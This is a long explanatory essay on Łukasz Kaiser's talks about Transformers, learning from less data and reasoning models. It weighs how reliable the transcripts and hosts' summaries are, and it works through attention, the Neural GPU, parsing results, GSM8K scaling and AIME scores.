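# Łukasz Kaiser's talks on deep learning and reasoning, 2017 to 2026

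## Who Łukasz Kaiser is and which of his talks are on record

Łukasz Kaiser is a Polish computer scientist who works on deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks on data. He co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* with seven others. The 2017 paper introduced the Transformer, the network design used in ChatGPT and most other current language models. Later, at OpenAI, he helped develop reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Since 2017 he has explained this research in lectures, keynotes and interviews, in English and Polish. He says he always comes back to the question of whether machines can learn from less data.

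Kaiser worked in logic before he turned to neural networks. According to the biography for his 2017 Stanford seminar, *Tensor2Tensor Transformers*, he took master's degrees in mathematics and computer science in Wrocław and a doctorate at RWTH Aachen in 2008. He then held a tenured research post at Paris 7 (Paris Diderot). The ILLC, the University of Amsterdam's institute for logic, lists his thesis as *Logic and Games on Automatic Structures*. Automatic structures are mathematical structures, often infinite, that finite automata (simple abstract machines) can describe. His training shows in his later talks, where he compares neural networks by how much memory and how many steps each can use.

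Kaiser recalled in *Learning Powerful Models* (2025), a talk to OpenAI's community for outside experts, that as a young man he wanted to "build a brain with computers". A doctorate in neural networks "was not very popular back then", so he did his in logic, which was also a calmer field. He said you could leave automata theory for a few years and the problems might still be there when you came back.

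He joined Google in late 2013. He worked first on semantic parsing, which turns sentences into formal representations of their meaning, and then moved to Google Brain, the company's deep learning group. There he co-wrote the Transformer paper and worked on TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, and on two smaller research libraries, Tensor2Tensor and Trax. In mid-2021 he left for OpenAI. The company Pathway credits him as a co-inventor of ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-5 and the reasoning models o1 and o3 in *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), its announcement of a debate in San Francisco. That wording is generous, because very large teams worked on these projects. In *The Future of Large Language Models by Lukasz Kaiser and Jan Chorowski* (2024), Pathway had called him a "core contributor" to GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which is probably more accurate.

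Kaiser was at OpenAI from 2021 until at least late 2025. He has probably left since, though neither he nor OpenAI appears to have announced a departure. In October 2025 the company introduced him as one of its research scientists, and on 23 December 2025 *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google* (2025), a long video interview, billed him as "Lead Researcher at OpenAI". For the debate on 5 May 2026, Pathway wrote that he "has worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Google Brain", which could describe a current or a former employee. In mid-2026 the notes to *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, an episode of Jacob Effron's podcast Unsupervised Learning, described him as a "former researcher at both Google Brain and OpenAI". That line is the only evidence that he has left, but a host would normally check such a thing with the guest.

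He also has a tie to Pathway, an AI company that hosted him in 2024 and 2026 and names him among its "investors and advisors", without specifying which he is. Pathway's accounts of him therefore come from a company with an interest in his reputation. The tie did not determine his public arguments. At the 2026 debate, the organisers cast him as the defender of the Transformer against Pathway's own chief scientific officer, Adrian Kosowski.

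### The talks

Most of the talks are easy to date. Kaiser gave *Deep Learning Decade* (2023), a keynote on GPT-4 for the Digital Tech Summit in Denmark, live from California on 9 November 2023. The masterclass on attention is harder to date. Raiymbek Akshulakov, then at Berkeley, recommended the video to other students in Akshulakov (2020), *Attention is all you need; Attentional Neural Network Models*, an entry last updated on 24 October 2020. The recording existed by then, but the entry doesn't give the host or the year of the lecture.

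Two other appearances are less well known. In June 2023 Kaiser returned to his old field with a lecture for the Vereniging voor Logica, the Dutch association for logic, which announced it in *How Logic Shapes Transformers* (2023). A panel on the role of logic in modern AI followed. In 2024 NVIDIA, the maker of most AI chips, put seven of the eight Transformer authors, including Kaiser, on stage with its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Most of the seven had founded companies by then.

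| Date | Venue | Title | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2017 | Stanford NLP seminar | *Tensor2Tensor Transformers: New Deep Models for NLP* | Kaiser's abstract and a biography |
| By October 2020 | Masterclass, host unconfirmed | *Attention is all you need; Attentional Neural Network Models* | Video, linked by Akshulakov |
| 6 June 2023 | Dutch association for logic | *How Logic Shapes Transformers* | Notices from Vereniging voor Logica and the ILLC |
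| 9 November 2023 | Digital Tech Summit, by video link | *Deep Learning Decade – GPT4 and Beyond* | Kaiser's abstract; no public slides |
| 2024 | GTC, NVIDIA's conference | Panel with the Transformer authors | Report by NVIDIA |
| April 2024 | Pathway meetup, San Francisco | *Deep Learning Past and Future: What Comes After GPT?* | Recording and a summary by Pathway |
| October 2025 (posted on the 8th) | OpenAI Forum | *Learning Powerful Models: From Transformers to Reasoners and Beyond* | Automatic transcript of Kaiser's talk and answers; host's summary |
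| 23 December 2025 (published) | "AI Podcast" video interview | *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google* | Recording, description and chapter list |
| Mid-2026 | Unsupervised Learning, episode 89 | *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are* | Recording, host's summary and chapter list |
| 5 May 2026 | Debate, San Francisco | *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers: The Deciding Round* | Announcement and biographies by Pathway |

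### How far to trust the records

The Forum talk has the fullest written record, a transcript of the lecture and the questions after it. Software produced the transcript, and nobody seems to have corrected it. Many of the errors are harmless, such as "scaling clause" for "scaling laws" and "Audemars theory" for what is presumably "automata theory".

Other transcription errors change the meaning. When Kaiser compares older models with reasoning models on a mathematics competition, he gives a score of about 13% for a model the transcript calls "for all". He almost certainly said "4o", meaning OpenAI's GPT-4o, but a hasty reader would assign the score to GPT-4. The mistake would matter little, because he adds that GPT-4's results were very similar. Near the end, when he names the biggest unsolved problem in reasoning research, the transcript has "RBC data". He clearly means "arbitrary data",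 given the rest of the talk, and this is the main point of the lecture.

The oddest error in the transcript comes early. After Kaiser credits an analogy to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, the transcript has him inviting Sutskever to tell the audience more about the company. Sutskever had left OpenAI the year before and was not on the programme. The passage repeats itself and breaks off in mid-sentence, and then the lecture resumes where it left off. Speech-recognition software sometimes fills gaps with fluent invented text, and that is very likely what happened here. This is a good reason to rely on points that Kaiser makes more than once, and to quote him only in short phrases whose meaning the surrounding sentences confirm.

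Hosts' summaries need a different kind of caution, because they are well written but don't always match what the speaker said. OpenAI's summary describes the Forum talk as "deeply values-aligned" and Kaiser as stressing that better learning keeps AI safe, beneficial and "accessible to all". In the transcript he hardly touches on safety; the word comes up when he talks about self-driving cars. He comes closest to discussing accessibility when he says, in answer to the last question, that university labs can do more in reasoning research than they could in large-scale pre-training. The summary's technical half, on learning from less data with more powerful models, is accurate.

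Pathway's summary of the 2024 meetup has a similar slant, putting retrieval, meaning the lookup of relevant documents for a model to read, at the centre of Kaiser's view of the future. Pathway's chief technology officer spoke next, also about retrieval, and pointed the audience to the company's developer site. Kaiser may well have said everything in the summary. But in the Forum talk, which survives in his own words, looking things up is one example of what a reasoning model can do, and not his main emphasis.

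Chapter lists reliably show which topics came up, but they reveal little about what Kaiser thinks. For example, the list for *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google* has an entry on whether a new "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, is coming, but his answer is in the recording. The abstracts are probably in his own words, but he would have written them before the talks, so they record what he planned to cover. The Stanford abstract is still valuable because it dates from about five weeks after the Transformer paper appeared, too early for hindsight. Organisers copy biographies from one another, sometimes word for word, so five that agree may come from a single source.

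Online collections of Kaiser's "lessons", with dozens of polished quotations, are best avoided as sources. A typical one, *Lessons from Lukasz Kaiser*, attributes five quotations to an OpenAI Forum talk from 2026, but the Forum talk on record is from October 2025, and none of the five appears in its transcript. It attributes another quotation, about Transformers, to his academic publications from Aachen, although he finished his doctorate there nine years before the Transformer existed. The other labels mostly give only the name of an event or podcast, with no time stamp. Some of the sentiments resemble things he has said, which makes the collection easier to mistake for a reliable source, but nothing in it is usable as evidence of his views.

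### Tokens, prediction and two kinds of training

Kaiser's arguments assume four basic ideas, and he explains most of them himself in the Forum talk.

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*. A token is usually a word, but Kaiser notes that complicated words are split into several tokens. For example, "unbelievable" might be split into "un", "believ" and "able". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, because a neural network can only do arithmetic.

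In *next-token prediction*, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over all the other tokens. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats these steps to produce a whole essay, one token per run.

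In *pre-training*, the model learns to make these predictions well. It starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and works through an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is whichever token the writer put next, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The penalty for each guess is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the process repeats.

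Kaiser says the models behind ChatGPT went through almost all of the internet this way. He recommends looking at a random sample of such training data rather than the parts of the internet that people choose to read. Whenever he has done so, he has been impressed by how much better the models turn out than the text they learned from.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding attempts that reach the right answer. Take a school problem of the kind Kaiser uses: Roger has five balls and buys three more, so how many does he have? The model writes several attempts, each with some working before the answer, and a program checks only the final number. If three attempts end in 8 and one ends in 15, training makes the tokens of the first three more likely in future and those of the fourth less likely. The model learns from working it wrote itself rather than imitating working written by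 a person.

The reward can also come from people. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on human judgements of which of its answers were better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Pathway lists among the subjects of Kaiser's 2024 talk. For reasoning models he mostly has automatic rewards in mind, where a checker compares the model's answer with the correct one. Both kinds of reward require a model that is sometimes right. A network with random weights would almost never produce the answer 8, let alone a proof, so there would be nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning for reasoning therefore starts with a pre-trained model.

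## Computational power and learnability: from recurrent networks to the Transformer

When Kaiser presented the Transformer at Stanford in July 2017, he argued for it by pointing to practical problems with recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which he wanted to replace. An RNN reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers, called the state, from step to step. Most RNNs used the long short-term memory (LSTM) design, in which learned gates control how much of the state to keep. In his abstract, Kaiser acknowledged that LSTMs had worked very well on language but complained of slow training, problems with long sequences and "implementation issues".

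The text of his slides, which survives in a copy on another website, gives the argument in more detail. An RNN can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. Graphics chips (GPUs) get their speed from doing thousands of calculations at once, so an RNN leaves much of the hardware idle, and Kaiser called RNNs "wasteful". RNNs also have trouble with long sentences, because information from the first word reaches the hundredth only after 99 updates of the state, any of which can overwrite it. Convolutional networks, which process a small window of words at every position in parallel, are faster, but they need a stack of layers to connect distant words.

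Translation systems already used RNNs with added attention, which let the network draw on any word of the source sentence as it wrote the translation. Kaiser asked why a network shouldn't drop the recurrence and use attention throughout. According to Akshulakov, the masterclass video covers the same model.

### Attention, step by step

For each token, the network multiplies the token's numbers by three learned tables of weights to produce three lists of numbers, called the *query*, *key* and *value*. The query encodes what kind of information is relevant to the token, the key encodes what kind the token contains, and the value holds the information itself. The better a token's query matches another token's key, the more of the other token's value it receives.

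In an example with made-up numbers, the network is updating "her" in the three tokens "Anna lost her". The query for "her" is (2, 0, 2, 0), which has d = 4 entries.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (10, 0) |
| lost | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (0, 10) |
| her | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (5, 5) |

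To score a match, the network multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds the results. For "Anna" that gives 2×2 + 0×0 + 2×1 + 0×0 = 6. The network then divides each score by √d and applies the *softmax*, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, here 23.80, so that the weights add up to 1. Finally, it multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. This gives 0.844 × (10, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 10) + 0.042 × (5, 5), or about (8.65, 1.35), which is mostly Anna's value.

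Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote these steps for all tokens at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one token per row. With three tokens, QKᵀ is a 3×3 table of scores, and the softmax works on each row separately. Dividing by √d reduces the large scores that long queries and keys produce, which would otherwise push nearly all the weight onto one token and leave gradient descent with almost nothing to adjust. Without this division, the scores above would stay at 6, 2 and 0, and "Anna" would get 98% of the weight. In the part of the model that writes text, the network also sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity. This makes their weights zero, so no token can draw on words that come after it.

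The formula ignores word order, so the network starts by adding a position signal to the numbers representing each token. The formula also averages, which obscures which information came from which token. On the Stanford slides, Kaiser put a sad face next to "a weighted average" and presented *multi-head attention* as the remedy. It runs several attention operations side by side, each with its own learned weights. The base model has eight of these heads. With only one, it scored 0.9 points lower on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.

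The translation results supported the practical case. The larger Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation after training for three and a half days on eight GPUs. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that Google's LSTM-based system had used about the same amount of computation to score 24.6. The base Transformer scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training, with about a seventh of that computation.

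Kaiser also showed six translations into French in which the right pronoun depends on meaning. In "The cow ate the hay because it was delicious", "it" refers to the hay. If "delicious" is replaced with "hungry", "it" refers to the cow, and French needs a different pronoun. Google Translate used the same pronoun in both versions of each sentence, so it got three of the six right. The Transformer got five. Six sentences are weak evidence, but they illustrate the kind of long-distance link that he hoped attention would capture.

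### The same history as a thesis

In the Forum talk of October 2025, Kaiser told this history again with a more general argument. He said that machines will learn from less data if researchers make computationally more powerful models learnable, meaning that they can be trained to good results in practice. He pictured powerful models and learnable models as two circles, an analogy he credited to Ilya Sutskever. Fifteen or twenty years earlier, many researchers had thought that the circles didn't overlap, because a powerful model would either memorise its data or be nearly impossible to train. Kaiser dated the first overlap to 2014, when Sutskever's work on sequence-to-sequence learning showed that a deep RNN could translate. Some people then thought the deep RNN might be the last model anyone would need. In Kaiser's account, the Transformer was the next powerful model to become learnable.

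The credit to Sutskever is well founded. Guerzhoy's *Overview* (2016), a lecture for a Toronto course, used slides by Sutskever that make the same division. They class the programming language Python as powerful but not learnable, since no learning algorithm of the time could turn examples into the right program. They class logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, as learnable but not powerful, and deep networks as both powerful and learnable. The link to data also predates Kaiser's talk. Beyer's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, an interview with Sutskever while he was at Google, listed attention among the takeaways as a promising route to powerful learning "that require[s] ever less data".

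Kaiser had believed at least half of the thesis for years, although it hardly appears in his Stanford talk. In *Deep Learning*, a three-day course in Warsaw that he probably taught in 2018, he offered students a classification of networks by "expressive power". He related it to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces given data. According to the course description, the course would also include examples of networks that write programs after being given little data.

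Kaiser said that computational power has a precise mathematical meaning, while learnability has no "truly great theory" yet. He compared the field to people who build planes by trial and error, without aerodynamics. Sutskever had similarly said in a 2015 podcast, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, that no theorem explains why training succeeds. Without a theory of learnability, the thesis is hard to refute, because if a powerful model fails, one can always say that nobody has made it learnable yet.

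### What power costs for 1,000 tokens

Kaiser measures power by the memory and the number of steps a model can use on an input of n tokens. An RNN has a single state of fixed size and does a fixed amount of work per token, so its memory is constant and it takes about n steps. A Transformer stores numbers for all n tokens and compares each token with the others, so its memory grows in proportion to n and it makes about n² comparisons. The table gives these figures for n = 1,000, with 512 numbers per token as in the base Transformer.

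| One layer, 1,000 tokens | RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in memory | 512 | 512,000 |
| Comparisons between tokens | none | 1,000,000 |
| Steps in sequence during training | 1,000 | a fixed number at any length |
| Steps from first token to last | 999 | 1 |

At 2,000 tokens, the RNN still has only its 512 numbers, while the Transformer makes four million comparisons, or about half as many if it attends only to earlier tokens. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the hardware can make all the comparisons at once. When the model writes, it must produce each token before starting the next, and Kaiser claimed the speed advantage only for training. The same limit applies to reasoning models, which write far more tokens.

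By 2025 Kaiser was presenting the n² as the source of the model's power, but in 2017, when most inputs were single sentences, it was a minor drawback accepted in exchange for parallel training. One comparison takes about d multiplications and one RNN step about d², where d, the number of values representing each token, is 512. For n tokens, the totals are therefore n²d and nd², as Kaiser showed at Stanford. For a sentence of 100 tokens, the comparisons take about 5 million multiplications and the RNN's steps about 26 million. At 1,000 tokens, the comparisons take about 512 million and the RNN's steps about 262 million.

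Kaiser was very optimistic about memory in 2017. On one of the Stanford slides, he calculated that ten years of text, at 20 million tokens a year and 4 bytes a token, comes to 800 megabytes. That would fit on a single GPU, so he asked whether models needed to compress what they read at all. But 4 bytes store only the token itself. A Transformer with 512 numbers per token, at 4 bytes each, would need about 410 gigabytes for every layer, and it would still have to compare the tokens with one another. In the Forum talk, he said that context, the text a model can draw on at once, is "practically very hard" to grow.

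### The Neural GPU: powerful but hard to train

Kaiser had encountered the gap between power and learnability two years before the Transformer. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) wanted a network that could learn a procedure from short examples and apply it to inputs of any length. Their hardest test was multiplying binary numbers. The school method takes about n² steps for n-digit numbers, but an RNN performs only about n.

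The Neural GPU writes the whole input into a grid 4 cells wide and as long as the input, with 24 numbers in each cell. It then runs one round of updates for every symbol of the input. Each round updates every cell at once from the 3×3 block around it, with the same weights everywhere. Two 20-bit numbers and the sign between them make 41 symbols, so the network runs 41 rounds; for 2,000-bit numbers it runs 4,001. The total work grows as the square of the input's length, like a Transformer's. However, the Neural GPU's rounds build on one another and their number grows with the input, while a Transformer has the same number of layers for any input, a difference that Kaiser's simple count of operations doesn't capture.

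Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on numbers of up to 20 bits. In tests, the best models added and multiplied numbers of up to 2,000 bits without error. An LSTM with attention, which had several times as many weights, learned 20-bit addition perfectly but got only 73% of sums right at 25 bits and none at 100. It never learned to multiply, even on its training examples. Some Neural GPU models learned to add 200-bit numbers correctly from about 2,000 training examples, but none learned to multiply from that few.

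Training was the weak point. For each result, Kaiser and Sutskever ran 729 versions with different settings and random starting weights, and usually only a few of them worked at 2,000 bits. They trained on short numbers first, added random noise, and began with six separate sets of weights that they gradually merged into one. Without this last technique, the network had trouble learning even its training examples of multiplication. They could not get it to multiply long decimal numbers at all. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) reports 7,290 runs for its experiment on binary multiplication alone.

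Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found that the successful models had not fully learned arithmetic either. They trained larger models on decimal multiplication by starting with base 2 and moving through base 4 to base 10. But a model that was nearly perfect on random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2 correctly and still fail when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Addition usually failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 binary places. In random numbers a carry goes that far about once in a million times, so the 2015 tests would almost never have revealed the error. The claim that the network learned "algorithms" is therefore too strong.

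Better engineering made the Neural GPU much easier to train. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) taught an improved version binary multiplication in 800 training steps, compared with 30,000 for the original. All their trained models handled inputs 100 times longer than the training examples with under 1% error. This fits Kaiser's view that persistent work can make a powerful model learnable. But by then he and his colleagues were turning to attention-based models, which could learn from ordinary text without such an elaborate schedule.

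### The parsing evidence

If more powerful models learn from less data, Transformers should beat RNNs where examples are scarce. In the Forum talk, Kaiser offered parsing as the scientific test of this and said Transformers outperform RNNs on it "by a lot".

Constituency parsing divides a sentence into nested phrases. In "The cow ate the hay", the phrase "the hay" sits inside the larger phrase "ate the hay". Vaswani and colleagues trained a four-layer Transformer on about 40,000 hand-parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, less than a hundredth of the 4.5 million sentence pairs they used for English–German translation. The Transformer scored 91.3 on F1, a 100-point measure that penalises wrong and missing phrases, while the RNN in the comparison scored 88.3. This closed about a quarter of the RNN's distance from a perfect score, which is a solid gain, though "by a lot" overstates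 it.

The choice of RNN for the comparison matters more than the size of the gap. The RNN was the LSTM with attention that Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues built in *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (2014). It could draw on every word of the input, so it was not the network with constant memory that Kaiser described in 2025. They also trained an LSTM without attention on the same 40,000 sentences, and it scored under 70. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding attention to an RNN, and removing the recurrence added three more points. This is good evidence for the thesis that access to more memory helps a model learn from few examples, but weaker evidence for the Transformer itself.

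Results with more data also support this. Vinyals and colleagues trained the LSTM without attention on about 7 million sentences labelled by a parser, and it reached 90.5, so it could learn the task but needed far more examples. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM with attention also shrank to less than a point when both were trained on millions of machine-parsed sentences, though there is less room for a gap when scores are this high.

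Still, one comparison at one data size can't establish how data-efficient a design is. The Transformer was much wider than the LSTM, with 1,024 numbers per token against 256 units per layer, and researchers had three more years of experience in training networks by the time it was built. The LSTM had the advantage of starting with word representations learned from 10 billion words of other text. A proper test would train matched models on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 sentences, several times each, and compare how many sentences each needs to reach the same score. Two versions of the Recurrent Neural Network Grammar, a recurrent design with built-in knowledge of tree structure, scored 91.7 and 93.3 with the same 40,000 sentences, higher than the Transformer, so such knowledge evidently can make up for a less powerful general design.

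Later work strengthened the case for using attention on small datasets. *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* (2018) describes a parser that scored 93.55 without outside data, a record for a single system at the time. However, the parser was specialised, and the record-setting version included an LSTM that processed the spelling of words.

Kaiser's other argument in the Forum talk was that ChatGPT can parse sentences although the internet contains few worked examples of parsing. This is much weaker evidence because the model had been trained on almost the whole internet before anyone asked it to parse, so it is unclear how much of its success came from a more powerful design and how much from the amount of text.

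## Learning from less data: the limits of scale and the case for reasoning models

In late 2023 Kaiser was still talking mostly about how far neural networks had come. In the abstract of his GPT-4 keynote that November, he recalled that in 2014 researchers had worried whether neural networks could do certain tasks at all. Many could hardly believe it when one translated English into German as well as an older phrase-based system. Less than a decade later, GPT-4 translated many languages without explicit training in translation and beat specialised systems at almost every language task. Kaiser didn't mention a shortage of data in the abstract.

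Kaiser talked about data in March 2024, on NVIDIA's panel of Transformer authors. BlockTempo, a Taiwanese news site, published a transcript in Chinese. Parts of it are garbled, so it indicates which topics he discussed but not his exact words. He apparently said that reasoning comes out of data and that the data needed to become richer. He also asked which knowledge a model should store and which it should look up, and which calculations it should leave to outside tools.

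A month later, the shortage was a main subject of *What Comes After GPT?*. According to Pathway, Kaiser said that more data and computation still gave better results but that data would soon become scarce. Models would then have to improve by training on fewer, better data points chosen by a retrieval system. Pathway's *Future of LLMs?*, a course page about the same talk, also describes a move from more data to better data. Kaiser mentioned an observation about parsing in the Transformer paper that people had missed, presumably that the model parsed well after training on only 40,000 sentences.

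Kaiser was already working on reasoning models by then. In the Forum talk he said the work had begun a few years before OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. He may have emphasised retrieval in public partly because he couldn't yet discuss the reasoning work.

### Atari games in two hours

Kaiser's concern with data predates these talks. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) started from the fact that people learn an Atari game in minutes, while some of the best programs needed tens or hundreds of millions of steps. They limited their own system, SimPLe, to 100,000 steps, about two hours of play.

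SimPLe used those steps to train a network that predicts the next screen and the reward from the last four screens and the player's action. A second network then learned to play inside this simulated game. After each round of practice, the system collected more real play and used it to improve the simulator, for 15 rounds in all. Prediction errors accumulate, so most practice runs lasted only 50 steps and began from a real screen.

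On more than half of the games, Rainbow, a leading method that doesn't use a simulator, needed at least twice as many real steps as SimPLe to reach the same score. But other researchers later retuned Rainbow-type methods for short play, and each side then did better on 13 games. SimPLe also took 15.2 million simulated steps, 152 for every real one. It used more computation to save data, and reasoning models make a similar trade.

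### The school mathematics curve

By October 2025, learning from less data had become central to Kaiser's account of AI. He told the Forum about taking a self-driving car to the metro in San Francisco. The car couldn't have driven him over the bridge to Berkeley, though a person with that much practice could drive anywhere in California. The problem is harder in science. Competition programmers can study 100,000 earlier examples, he said, but a mathematician may find only three or four papers on the object they are studying.

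His remedy is a computationally more powerful model, and the simplest way to get one is to add layers. But the training data then has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (the model's weights). Kaiser illustrated this with GSM8K, a set of school word problems. He said that models from between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 solved about 35% of them, and that the scaling curve implied that solving 60% would take "hundreds of trillions of parameters". The internet doesn't hold enough text to train a model that large.

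The curve comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which Kaiser co-wrote. The researchers paid people to write 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on worked solutions to 7,500 of the problems and tested them on the rest. Assuming that every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points to the score, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, or 10,000 trillion, to solve 80% of the test problems. They called the extrapolation naive and gave no figure for 60% in the text.

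If Kaiser's 35% belongs to the largest model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a straight line from there to 80% at 10¹⁶ parameters rises about 9.5 points per tenfold increase in size. It crosses 60% at about 77 trillion parameters. Kaiser's figure is therefore somewhat high, but a model 440 times the size of GPT-3 was equally infeasible.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues proposed a different remedy from the one in Kaiser's talk. Their method combined written steps and automatic marking, both ingredients of later reasoning models. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. At test time the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one that the verifier scored highest. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly beat a 175-billion-parameter model without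 it, a gain equivalent to about a 30-fold increase in size. When they trained the 6-billion-parameter model to give only the answer, without written steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

The extrapolation soon failed. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports 81.5% on GSM8K for a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a verifier, nearly eight million times smaller than the estimate. That model had learned from synthetic problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5, so it needed more data. The GSM8K results are good evidence that adding parameters alone was a poor plan, but weaker evidence that reasoning models were the only way forward.

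### Training on chains of thought

Researchers usually build a reasoning model by taking an ordinary pre-trained Transformer and using reinforcement learning to make chains of thought that end in correct answers more likely.

Ordinary gradient descent can't do this on its own. In pre-training, the text contains the right next token at every position, so the software can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty. Nobody supplies the right tokens for a chain of thought, and the answer depends on tokens that the software drew at random. If a small change in the weights raises a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.61, the drawn token either stays the same or changes to a different one, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

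The way round this is to improve the average reward. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the standard set-up, in which a correct answer earns r = 1 and a wrong one r = 0. Over all the chains y that the model might write, the average is

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

where π(y) is the probability of writing y. Each reward is all or nothing, but π(y) changes smoothly with the weights, so J does have a slope. The software can estimate it from a few samples.

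In the problem about Roger's balls, three of four attempts were right, so the average reward is 0.75. Many methods weight each chain by its reward minus this average, which gives each correct chain 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 and the wrong one −0.75. A gradient step then raises or lowers the probability of every token in a chain according to that weight. In this simple version, a pointless detour in a correct chain gets the same credit as the decisive step. If all four attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

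Since the slope no longer has to pass through every step, a chain can also include calls to outside tools. Kaiser gave the example of asking when the San Francisco zoo opens today. A model without tools would have to memorise the opening hours of every zoo in the world, and they might have changed since its training. A reasoning model can search the web, read the zoo's page and pick out the time. It needs to practise on only a few examples, including awkward cases such as a page in another language, and the same strategy then works for any zoo. The model needs less training data because it can look up the remaining facts later, as long as they exist somewhere.

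### What 10,000 tokens of thought cost

Take a question of 1,000 tokens and a chain of thought of 10,000, with 512 numbers per token as in the base Transformer.

| | Answering at once | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in context when the answer starts | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Numbers in memory, per layer | 512,000 | 5,632,000 |
| Comparisons, by Kaiser's n² | 1 million | 121 million |
| Passes through the model up to the first answer token | 1 | 10,001 |

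Total computation increases less than 121-fold, because multiplying each token's numbers by the model's weights takes only 11 times as much work. The problem in the last row is harder to solve, because the model has to generate its reasoning one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, the user waits 100 seconds. Kaiser showed a model that spent 23 minutes reasoning about a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

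In return, the model can use more memory and more steps on harder problems. At the NVIDIA panel, several of the Transformer's authors had hoped for this kind of adaptive computation. NVIDIA quotes Jakob Uszkoreit on "spending the right amount of effort" on each problem.

Kaiser called the computational power of reasoning models almost unlimited, and there is theory to support him. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared Transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A person can easily track the order of five cups as someone rearranges them n times. A Transformer that answers at once has a fixed number of layers and, under a widely believed conjecture, can't do this for every n. With a chain of thought, it can write down the order after each move, so each step depends only on the previous order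 and the next move.

The length of the chain determines how much this helps. A chain that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, about 10 tokens for an input of 1,000, adds very little. One that grows in proportion to the input's length is enough for the cups and for every other task that a finite automaton can do. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, Transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

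More generally, t tokens of thought on an input of n tokens allow at least t steps of a Turing machine and at most about t² + n², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 tokens of thought on 1,000 of input, that is between 10,000 and 101 million steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, adds that a chain of thought of unlimited length can simulate any Turing machine.

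These proofs assume idealised attention and slightly altered layers. They support Kaiser's view on expressive power, but they establish only that suitable weights exist and leave open whether training would find them.

### Do the AIME scores show learning from little data?

Kaiser's main evidence for learnability was how models scored on the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students. He gave scores of about 13% for GPT-4o, 56% for o1-preview and 83% for o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) has the same figures and explains how the company got them.

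| 2024 AIME | Most common of 64 answers | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.4% | 9.3% |
| o1-preview | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| o1 | 83.3% | 74.4% |

Kaiser's figures are thus majority-vote scores, and a user who asked once would have got the lower ones. The jump is very large by either measure. By October 2025, he said, models were above 90% and had basically solved the exam.

He read them as a result about data. Training on the whole internet had taken the models to 13%, and reinforcement learning on a much smaller set of mathematics and coding problems then took them to 80 or 90%. OpenAI likewise called the process "highly data-efficient", but its announcement doesn't give the number of problems. In a smaller experiment, described in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 problems. Its score on four years of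 AIME questions rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

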